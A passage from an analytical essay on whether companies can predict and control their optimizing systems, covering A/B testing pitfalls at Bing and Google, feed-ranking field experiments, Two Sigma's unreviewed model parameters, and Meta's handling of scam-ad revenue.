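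Facebook's researchers found that rewarding comments encouraged outrage. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar problem on X. Researchers surveyed 715 users about their values and compared the posts in their "For You" feeds with those from accounts they followed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with things that anger them, and the platform wrongly counts this as interest.

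These findings are compatible because Li and Gao measured the reliability of sources, while the Stanford researchers measured agreement with users' values. A rule that requires replies might reduce the reach of unreliable websites and also promote arguments. X can see that someone replied, but it cannot tell why from the count alone.

Companies can learn more about what their feeds reward by asking users, and evidence from litigation suggests that Meta did. Parents in 27 US states are suing over harm they say social media did to their children. Their complaint draws on internal Meta documents obtained by subpoena. According to CBS News, it alleges that Meta periodically showed young users emotionally gripping content, some of it violent, to raise engagement. It also cites a 2020 survey in which about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content, and a 2021 survey in which 8% of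 users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing self-harm content within the past week. If those figures are accurate, Meta had evidence, independent of users' clicks, about what its feeds were showing them.

European regulators have so far not penalized X for how it ranks posts. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the three breaches concerned the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

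## Can platforms predict and steer what a change to ranking will do?

Ranking teams rarely need to predict what a change will do, because they can run an A/B test first. The engineer who led Instagram's switch to a ranked feed in 2016 describes this in Future, a magazine from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The models have billions of weights, so nobody can fully work out how they reach a prediction. Engineers instead "experiment and observe their effects", and a ranking team may have thousands of these tests running at once.

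A company that steers by experiment can still have effective control even if it can't predict what a ranking change will do, provided its experiments reveal bad changes before they reach everyone.

### How often do engineers guess right?

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of them a year. A typical test lasts three days to three months.

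Most ideas that companies test fail to improve the metric they were meant to improve, even though professionals thought each one worth building. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft succeeded. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives success rates of 15% for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, about 10% for Netflix, Booking.com and Google's advertising business, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These figures are rough because companies count successes differently, and a low rate may partly mean that earlier teams had already found the easy improvements.

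When few ideas work, a sizeable share of apparent successes are due to luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. A well-designed test detects 80 of them. By the usual statistical standard, about 2.5% of the other 900, or 22, will also look like improvements. If the company launches all 102, more than a fifth of the changes will do nothing. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer recommend repeating any test with a surprising result.

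### How a bug at Bing looked like a success

Bing once ran an experiment with a bug that gave users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues (2012), queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Senior executives judged Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so by those measures the bug was a large improvement.

People searched more because the first attempt had not found what they wanted. They also clicked on more ads, since the ads now compared well with the results around them. A simple equation separates the good reasons for a rise in queries from the bad ones:

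Queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More sessions suggest that people find the search engine useful enough to come back, while more queries within a session often mean that they are struggling. In the invented figures below, the bug raises queries by 10% and revenue by 30%, and the last column shows the results after people have begun to give up on the site.

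| Per user, per month | Normal results | Bug, at first | Bug, after users drift away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Queries | 20 | 22 | 17.6 |
| Revenue | $1.00 | $1.30 | $1.04 |

If a ranking change made search results worse, a team that tracks queries would at first think it had succeeded and discover its mistake later. A team that tracks revenue would still see a gain after losing a fifth of its visits. Sessions per user is the only one of these measures that never improves, and Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of the measure Bing uses to judge experiments. They recommend reducing queries per session, as long as people still find what they came for.

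The last column is realistic. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Bing's engineers distrusted the first experiment's excellent numbers because they knew it contained a bug. A team would have no such warning about a ranking change that made results slightly worse, and would launch it if they were using the wrong metric. Even sessions per user cannot show whether a change would attract new users or put them off, because the designers of an experiment fix the number of people in each group.

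Tests can guide a company well when it has a better measure. Bing (2013) describes a test of extra links inside ads, which raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because the ads took up more space. Showing fewer ads per query removed the harm to users, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year.

### What users learn after the test ends

Ad blindness is the habit of ignoring ads, which people learn over months as they find that the ads are not worth clicking. A two-week test of a page with more ads therefore tends to overstate their long-term revenue. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured this habit at Google and describe their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015).

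Showing more ads has a large immediate effect on clicks. This effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and the variation can hide the slow effect of learning even in a long test. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore ended the treatment after several months and showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

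That method produces no result until the treatment is over, so they added a second experiment. Each day they picked a new random group, showed it the changed ads for that day only, and compared it with the group that had been seeing those ads for months. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only the long-exposed group had had time to learn from them.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click shifted gradually and then levelled off. They attribute the direction of the shift to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Good ads made people more willing to click on later ones.

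Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing its ad auction to take account of an ad's long-term effect on users, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business. Google had found a slow effect, modelled it and corrected for it, which is strong evidence that a company can learn to predict how its users will change. But each data point in the model took about three months to collect, and the effects of changing the page's layout were much harder to predict than the effects of changing the quality of the ads.

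### Short tests are usually right, except about quality

Most changes do not cause such delayed harm. The experts in the workshop agreed that an effect rarely switches between good and bad over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The experts named three exceptions: pricing experiments, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and changes to how a system weighs the quality or relevance of content. The last matters most for feeds.

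| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from a random group's ranking | After a month, higher activity by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown | After two years, lower activity |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time than in the holdout group |
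| Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent |

A company that trusted the early results would have wrongly chosen lower quality all three times. These errors do not cancel out over many tests, so a feed could drift towards clickbait through decisions that each looked well supported.

How often this happens is unclear. The workshop's participants suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published accounts because they make good stories. But platforms run few long experiments and usually stop those with large early effects, good or bad, so they have few chances to observe a reversal.

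Even an effect that keeps its direction can grow a great deal over time. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows the same kind of curve as ad blindness, only about 15% of the final effect is visible after one week and 28% after two, so a small loss of users could easily go unnoticed at that stage.

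Companies could instead predict the long-term effect from short-term signs, but the prediction can fail once they act on it. Goodhart's law therefore also applies to the measure meant to protect against it. One participant gave the example of a platform where people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60 too. A team could raise activity on day 7 by notifying everyone that day, without making anyone more likely to stay.

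### When the two groups affect each other

An A/B test compares two groups on the assumption that neither affects the other. But on a social network, people in one group see what people in the other share, as happened in Twitter's long-running comparison of its ranked and unranked timelines. The ranking model can also carry effects between groups, even if their users never interact.

Suppose a new algorithm shows recent videos more often to half the users. The platform learns from their clicks which recent videos are good. If the old algorithm trains on the same data, it will start to recommend those videos too, and the measured difference between the two groups will be too small. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem and notes that keeping the groups' data separate is often infeasible. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*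 (2026), which reports a field experiment on a platform with this kind of shared training, reduced the bias by treating only 10% of users, but its estimates are probably still too low.

Tests that favour some creators or videos over others can err in the opposite direction. Suppose users watch 100,000 videos a day, divided equally between two halves of the catalogue. The platform boosts one half, which now gets 60,000 views while the other gets 40,000, so the boost appears to raise views by 50%. If the platform then boosts every video, each half goes back to 50,000 views, because people have no more time to watch than before. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows how this competition between videos biases the usual estimates.

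Simultaneous tests can also interfere with one another. Kohavi, in *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*, calculates that a Bing user was in 15 experiments at once and so received one of about 30 billion possible versions of the site. Nobody can examine every combination, so engineers generally assume the changes work independently.

That assumption can fail. Suppose two teams each test a change on a random 10% of users. Either change alone raises visits by 2%, but together they clutter the page and lower visits by 1%. Only 1% of users see both during the tests, so each team measures a gain of about 1.5%. If both teams then launch, all users see both changes and visits fall by 1%. To guard against this, Bing kept 10% of users out of all experiments and replaced that group once a year. Comparing such a group with other users can show that a year's changes did harm in total, but not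 which ones to undo.

### Dependencies that engineers do not know about

Some of the interactions happen inside the software. A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so changing one input can change how the model uses the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues saw this while maintaining machine learning systems at Google, and call it "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

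The problem spreads when one team's model depends on another's output. Suppose one team builds a model that predicts which posts are spam, and a second team uses its scores to rank comments without telling the first. When the first team improves its model, the scores shift and the comment ranking gets worse. Neither team has made a mistake that its own tests would catch. Sculley and colleagues call the second team's system an undeclared consumer. Similarly, if engineers train a second model to compensate for the first one's errors, fixing those errors later may make the combined system worse.

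Two systems can affect each other even when their code isn't connected. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to either alters what people click, and therefore the data the other learns from. Sculley and colleagues give another example, in which trading models at two different companies affect each other. This resembles what happened to the funds in August 2007.

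Their paper draws on experience at one company and doesn't measure how common these problems are. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning systems, each at a different company or on a different application. The title paraphrases one of the engineers.

Many of the engineers' employers therefore released a new model in stages, first to test systems and then to growing shares of customers, with an engineer approving each step. Staged release limits the damage from a bad prediction only if someone notices the damage. One engineer had to wait at least two weeks to learn how a model was performing. Another recalled that a colleague had accidentally swapped two variables. Training accuracy remained high, and the team found the mistake only because someone happened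 to read the code closely.

The most relevant interview for feeds was with an engineer who had worked on recommender systems at a large company. The engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, which recalls the monitoring desks at Citigroup. The company had also added filters to catch particular errors and kept them after the models improved, because removing one might cause a failure elsewhere. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how many companies work this way, but they suggest that Sculley and colleagues' concerns apply beyond Google.

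### Changes that did what the company wanted

Platforms do much better when they want to show people more or less of something they can identify. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer with harmful misinformation. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they did not subscribe to.

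YouTube chose both the definition and the measure, so an outside check is useful. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked recommendations beside videos from more than a thousand popular channels. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steeply after the announcement and then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their starting point. The reduction was real but smaller than by YouTube's measure, and maintaining it took continued work.

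Facebook showed after the US election of November 2020 that it could change its feed within days. As false claims of fraud spread, it gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. The New York Times reported that large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Facebook let it lapse.

Staff can also override the ranking system. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could "heat" a video, adding it to people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views, and that heated videos accounted for 1–2% of daily views. A month later the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Many users then found their feeds full of Musk's posts.

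In all these cases the company wanted to change how often people saw something, which it controlled directly. It did not have to forecast how users or publishers would adapt, which is where Facebook's 2018 change went wrong. The cases are good evidence that platforms can intervene quickly once someone senior decides to, and they make it harder for a company to argue that its feed is beyond its influence. They are weaker evidence on whether a company can predict the effects on what people believe.

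### What field experiments on feeds have found

Meta and a group of academics tested the effects of changing feed ranking during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed (Guess et al., 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

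People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer posts with insults or slurs. Their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, did not change measurably. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but also had no detectable effect on their opinions.

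These results are evidence against the idea that ranking alone drives political division, at least over three months. They cannot show what effects years of ranking had already had, or how politicians and publishers would behave if everyone's feed changed.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues raised the further objection that Facebook had introduced its emergency election measures during the experiment, so the ranked feed was unusual for part of the comparison. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by at least 24% during that period. The comparison was still valid for the autumn of 2020, because Guess and colleagues had assigned the feeds at random, but it may have made Facebook's algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it was in ordinary times. The fall is also further evidence that the emergency measures worked.

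Later researchers experimented on X without the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in these feelings across the US population. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts.

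This does not contradict the Facebook study, because a newest-first feed changes many things at once and some of the effects may offset each other. Moving one kind of post is a more precise change, and X could make it itself.

In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative.

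The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, for people who had already used a ranked feed for years, so it could have missed such an effect. A platform also cannot fully undo a ranking change by restoring the old code, because the old code would choose from the accounts users follow, and those have changed.

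## Has a company lost control if it knows about a fault and leaves it?

Most of the companies described so far understood a fault only after it had done damage. But staff at the hedge fund Two Sigma knew for years that colleagues could alter its trading models without review, and staff at Meta kept estimates of how much the company earned from fraudulent ads. Two Sigma's fault lasted because nobody decided how to fix it. Meta had fixes that worked, and people dispute why it did not use them more.

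### Numbers that researchers could change at Two Sigma

Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion and trades on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying the findings. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the SEC found that Two Sigma kept the code of its live models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineers could update. As the models came to need more parameters (the numbers the code uses in its calculations), researchers began storing many of them in a separate database. Researchers and various other staff could overwrite these parameters without approval, even though changing one can alter a model's trades as much as changing the code.

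Some of them were decorrelation parameters, which stop a fund from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one model's forecast, based on signs that a share is cheap, would lead the fund to buy 100 shares. A newer model's forecast would also lead it to buy 100, but 80% of that forecast rests on the same signs. A decorrelation parameter removes the overlap, so the newer model adds only 20 shares and the fund buys 120. If someone resets the parameter as though there were no overlap, the fund buys 200, and the newer model appears to contribute five times as much as before.

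In early 2019, staff told senior managers at Two Sigma about the open database. Several people and groups, including one of the firm's founders, proposed remedies but could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that efforts to restrict access were under way. That June an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Colleagues restored them before the market opened, and the firm then limited access to certain engineers and required a written request for each change.

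By then one modeler had been altering decorrelation parameters for about seven months. The modeler continued until August 2023 and changed 14 live models in all, sometimes undetected and sometimes by filing tickets that the modeler knew nobody would question. The ticket system controlled who entered a number but didn't require anyone to check what effect it would have.

The changes raised the returns of some funds and accounts by more than $400 million and lowered the returns of others by $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Clients as a whole were more than $235 million better off, so a manager who watched only total returns would have seen no reason to investigate. Two Sigma discovered the changes when it began monitoring the database, more than four years after the first warnings.

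The modeler's lawyer argued in a court petition that Two Sigma had "no policy or practice covering the changes" and blamed any loss on the firm's weak controls. That argument may help the modeler, but it makes the firm's control look worse. In response to the settlement, Two Sigma pointed out that it had reported the problem itself, compensated clients promptly and improved its procedures.

Two Sigma seems to have gained little from the delay beyond some convenience for its researchers. The firm had an accurate warning, as Citigroup did from its auditors in 2020, but people senior enough to act on it discussed the remedy for three years without reaching a decision.

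### What Meta's staff estimated about scam ads

In late 2025 Reuters published stories based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for the stories, which the prize organization reproduces. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents "present a selective view". After a later story he wrote that Reuters was "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts", according to Fortune (2025).

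Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. "Higher risk" ads were those with clear signs of fraud. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a better one.

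Rima Amin, a Meta security policy manager, later told a London advertising conference that "real scams" made up perhaps 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). Meta may well be right that the 10.1% figure was too high, but its own estimate still comes to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion of that year's $164.5 billion revenue. That range is close to the internal estimate for higher-risk ads.

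Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If 1,000 advertisers each score 80% and the estimates are accurate, Meta bans none of them, although 800 are fraudsters. If the only alternative to a ban were to do nothing, this threshold would suit a company that thought banning one honest advertiser was as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters active (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

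Meta was also more lenient with large customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after the advertiser had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed active after more than 500 strikes. An account that runs thousands of ads will get more false alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

### How penalty bids change the auction

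In 2024 Meta began using what it calls penalty bids, which make suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold pay more to win an ad auction. The ad with the highest total value still wins.

Reuters does not give the formula for the penalty, but a simple version shows the effect. Suppose the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. One scam ad enters each of 100 auctions, and the best legitimate ad in each is worth 3 cents. The scam ad is worth 3.5 cents in 60 of the auctions and 6 cents in the other 40. Now suppose Meta deducts 2 cents from the value of every suspected scam ad.

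| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads shown | 100 | 40 |
| Price of each scam ad | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| Revenue from scam ads | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Honest ads shown | 0 | 60 |
| Revenue from honest ads | $0.00 | $0.90 |
| Total revenue | $3.00 | $2.90 |

The weaker scam ads now count as 1.5 cents, so honest ads beat them and pay that amount. The stronger ones count as 4 cents and still win, but they must pay 5 cents to cover the penalty. Total revenue falls slightly. Stone says this also happened in Meta's tests, and that scam reports declined. He says the penalties are meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. If those results are right, Meta did not profit overall from the penalties, though it earned more from each scam ad that still won. The scams that still win also tend to be the ones that can afford the highest bids, probably because they take the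 most from their victims.

Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much a decline in scam reports is worth celebrating. Reports measure scams only indirectly, and users may stop sending them if Meta doesn't act on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

Personalization makes the penalty less effective at protecting the users more likely to lose money. Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to users' interests. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click, the penalty is 2 cents, and a competing honest ad is worth 3 cents. If the model predicts a 1% chance that a cautious user will click on the scam ad, that ad is worth 2 cents before the penalty and nothing after it, so the honest ad wins. For a user who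 has clicked on several scams, the model might predict 3%. The scam ad is then worth 6 cents, or 4 after the penalty, and it wins. Accurate click prediction can therefore direct scams to vulnerable people even if nobody tells the system to look for them. Reuters quotes no specific reply from Meta on personalization or on the 95% threshold.

Another Meta tool can make a scam more persuasive. Horwitz tested the company's defences by running ads that promised a return of 10% a week, and the ads reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's software offered AI-written alternatives, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined them and told the people who responded that the ads were a test.

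### How much revenue Meta would give up

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If scams made up 3–4% of revenue, as Amin suggested for 2024, the team could have removed scams accounting for at most about a twentieth of that revenue before reaching the limit.

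Staff also compared the revenue with the likely fines. They expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads that carried higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to a November 2024 strategy document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, which would still be more than half of the 2024 share.

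Meta's business in China is the best test of the two readings, because a fix there demonstrably worked. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Those ads brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

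Part of the reason was an exemption for the 11 large agencies through which Meta sells most of its Chinese ads. When Meta's software flags an ad from one of their accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. One employee wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives".

Meta set up a team to address the problem, and in the second half of 2024 the banned share fell from 19% to 9%. Late that year, after what staff described as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg), the company asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. Meta also again let in new Chinese agencies for a time. By mid-2025 the banned share was about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding, and that his instruction was to "redouble efforts"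 everywhere, including China.

In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads into line with ads from elsewhere and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said this let Meta focus on the most serious risks to users worldwide. In May staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, more than three-quarters of it through accounts with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that produced $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

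### Lawsuits and a European finding in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would expand identity checks so that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May, claiming that the company "knowingly facilitates and profits from" billions of scam ads (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited from scam*). The county also alleges that internal guardrails blocked costly anti-scam measures (The Next Web, *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. It alleges that Meta used account data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams (Rhode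 Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Both complaints rely heavily on the Reuters documents, so they add little independent evidence about what Meta knew.

The European Commission preliminarily found against Meta on 3 December, after its own investigation. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam ads but "failed to learn from previous experiences", and the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. The Commission also considers that Meta never properly assessed how likely and how severe the harm was. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and cited the ads and accounts it had removed, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

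The American plaintiffs accuse Meta of deliberately profiting, but much of the Commission's description would also fit an organization that is bad at acting on what it knows.

### How people get used to a known fault

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how organizations come to accept such faults by studying why NASA kept flying the space shuttle with rubber seals it knew were being damaged. The design required that hot gas never reach the seals, but on the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the seal had a margin of safety, so NASA kept flying. As more shuttles returned safely with eroded seals, NASA came to treat erosion as an expected and acceptable risk, until the Challenger accident killed seven astronauts.

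Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from their own standard, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes the standard. She concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the ones before it. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

Each year without an accident may similarly have made the open database look less urgent to Two Sigma's staff, but nobody has published enough of their discussions to confirm this.

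Parts of Meta's record also fit normalization. Its safety staff estimated that the company mishandled 96% of valid scam reports, and they hoped in future to dismiss no more than 75%. In April 2024 staff had warned safety leaders that China needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm", and within a year managers were treating a high level of harm there as something to maintain. But the engineers Vaughan studied believed the seals would hold, whereas Meta's staff described the harm in writing and weighed the revenue from it against the expected fines. Vaughan looked for much the same kind of calculation at NASA and did not find it. Normalization can explain how employees got used to the scams, but it explains less well why the company gave up a method that had halved them.

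### Evidence that would separate choice from inability

On one reading, Meta's record shows control. It could measure the problem, it halved the Chinese share within months, and its staff believed it could verify every advertiser in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and Meta decided against it. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, Meta verified advertisers there before the deadline. Its knowledge and tools were much the same as before, and only the cost of not acting had changed. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures.

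The opposing view is that an organization that cannot act on what its staff know has lost control, even if its engineers could in principle fix the fault. Policy staff at Meta planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but postponed it and then cancelled it after leaders changed their minds. No reason is on record. The repair in Taiwan was also limited because it was local. Meta's ad system responded to the block by showing the same advertisers' ads more often in other countries, and staff concluded that the harm would move with the ads.

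A company that refuses to fix a known fault leaves different evidence from one that cannot decide whether to fix it, though the two may look the same to an employee whose proposal is not acted on.

| What to look for | If the company chose to leave the fault | If the company was unable to act |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the decision | Someone with authority weighed a remedy and refused it | Staff proposed remedies and nobody ruled on them |
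| Response to a higher penalty | A prompt repair that works | Delay, or a repair that fails |
| Response to an order from the top | The fault shrinks | The fault persists |

Two Sigma fits the last column on the first two rows. Its staff proposed remedies but got no decision, and the repair that followed the accident did not work. Meta mostly fits the middle column on the same rows, so its scam ads are better evidence of unwillingness than of lost control. The rerouting from Taiwan is an exception, because the optimizer undid part of the company's repair.

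The third row depends on which account of the Chinese team is right. If Zuckerberg's intervention led Meta to pause a successful effort, the company did what its chief executive wanted. If he told staff to redouble their efforts in China, as Stone maintains, the banned share then rose from 9% to about 16% against his instructions. Stone's account reflects better on Zuckerberg's motives, but it implies that Meta had less control over its ad business. The text of the instruction and a record of what managers did with it would largely settle the matter.

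Meta has promised that 90% of its advertising revenue will come from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, which offers another imperfect test of whether it can control scams. A large fall in scams would suggest that Meta could have acted years earlier. If scams continued at the same rate, that would suggest that Meta can't stop them, but it might also mean that the checks were too easy to pass. When Meta resumed verifying Chinese agencies in 2024, it found that half of the advertising from the new agencies broke its rules.

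## Which features of a company predict loss of control?

Knight left its error messages unread, Citigroup tested each of its systems separately, and Two Sigma let staff change live models without review. Accounts of failures describe only companies that failed, so they can't show whether habits like these cause companies to lose control. Many other companies may have the same habits without coming to harm.

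### What a list of failures cannot show

Suppose 10 of 100 trading firms have had a serious failure, and a regulator finds that 9 of the 10 had ignored an internal warning. Ignoring a warning predicts failure only if it was less common among the other 90 firms, which the regulator had no reason to investigate.

| | If most firms ignore warnings | If few firms ignore warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Failed firms that had ignored a warning | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
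| Other firms that had ignored a warning | 81 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Failure rate among firms that ignored a warning | 10% | 33% |
| Failure rate among firms that did not | 10% | 1.4% |

Ignoring a warning doesn't predict failure in the left column, but it raises the failure rate more than twentyfold in the right column. A study of only the ten failures would produce just the first row, which is the same in both columns, so it couldn't be used to tell the two cases apart.

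Hindsight adds to the problem. An investigator who knows that a system failed can keep looking until they find some departure from good practice, and most companies probably have at least one.

A better method is to measure a feature in many companies, including those that did well, and compare the companies' results. Economists and sociologists have done this for banks, which publish detailed reports every year. Their studies cover financial risk in general rather than optimizers, so they provide only indirect evidence.

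### Banks with more powerful risk managers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings to build a yearly index of how much power each bank gave the people responsible for limiting its risks. Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

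Many banks scored poorly on these components. The risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records. In 69% of the records, no independent member of the risk committee had worked in finance.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with one another, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the same rise was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk. The average bank lost 4.7% on those days, so its loss would be about 4.4% by the first estimate and 4.1% by the second. Banks that had scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was 10.64%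 lower for each standard deviation.

These differences are modest, and the index may not have caused them. A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, in which case raising the officer's pay at a reckless bank would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They tried by using changes at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's index, and the link with tail risk remained. But they could not identify which part of the index mattered. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a significant link with tail risk on its own.

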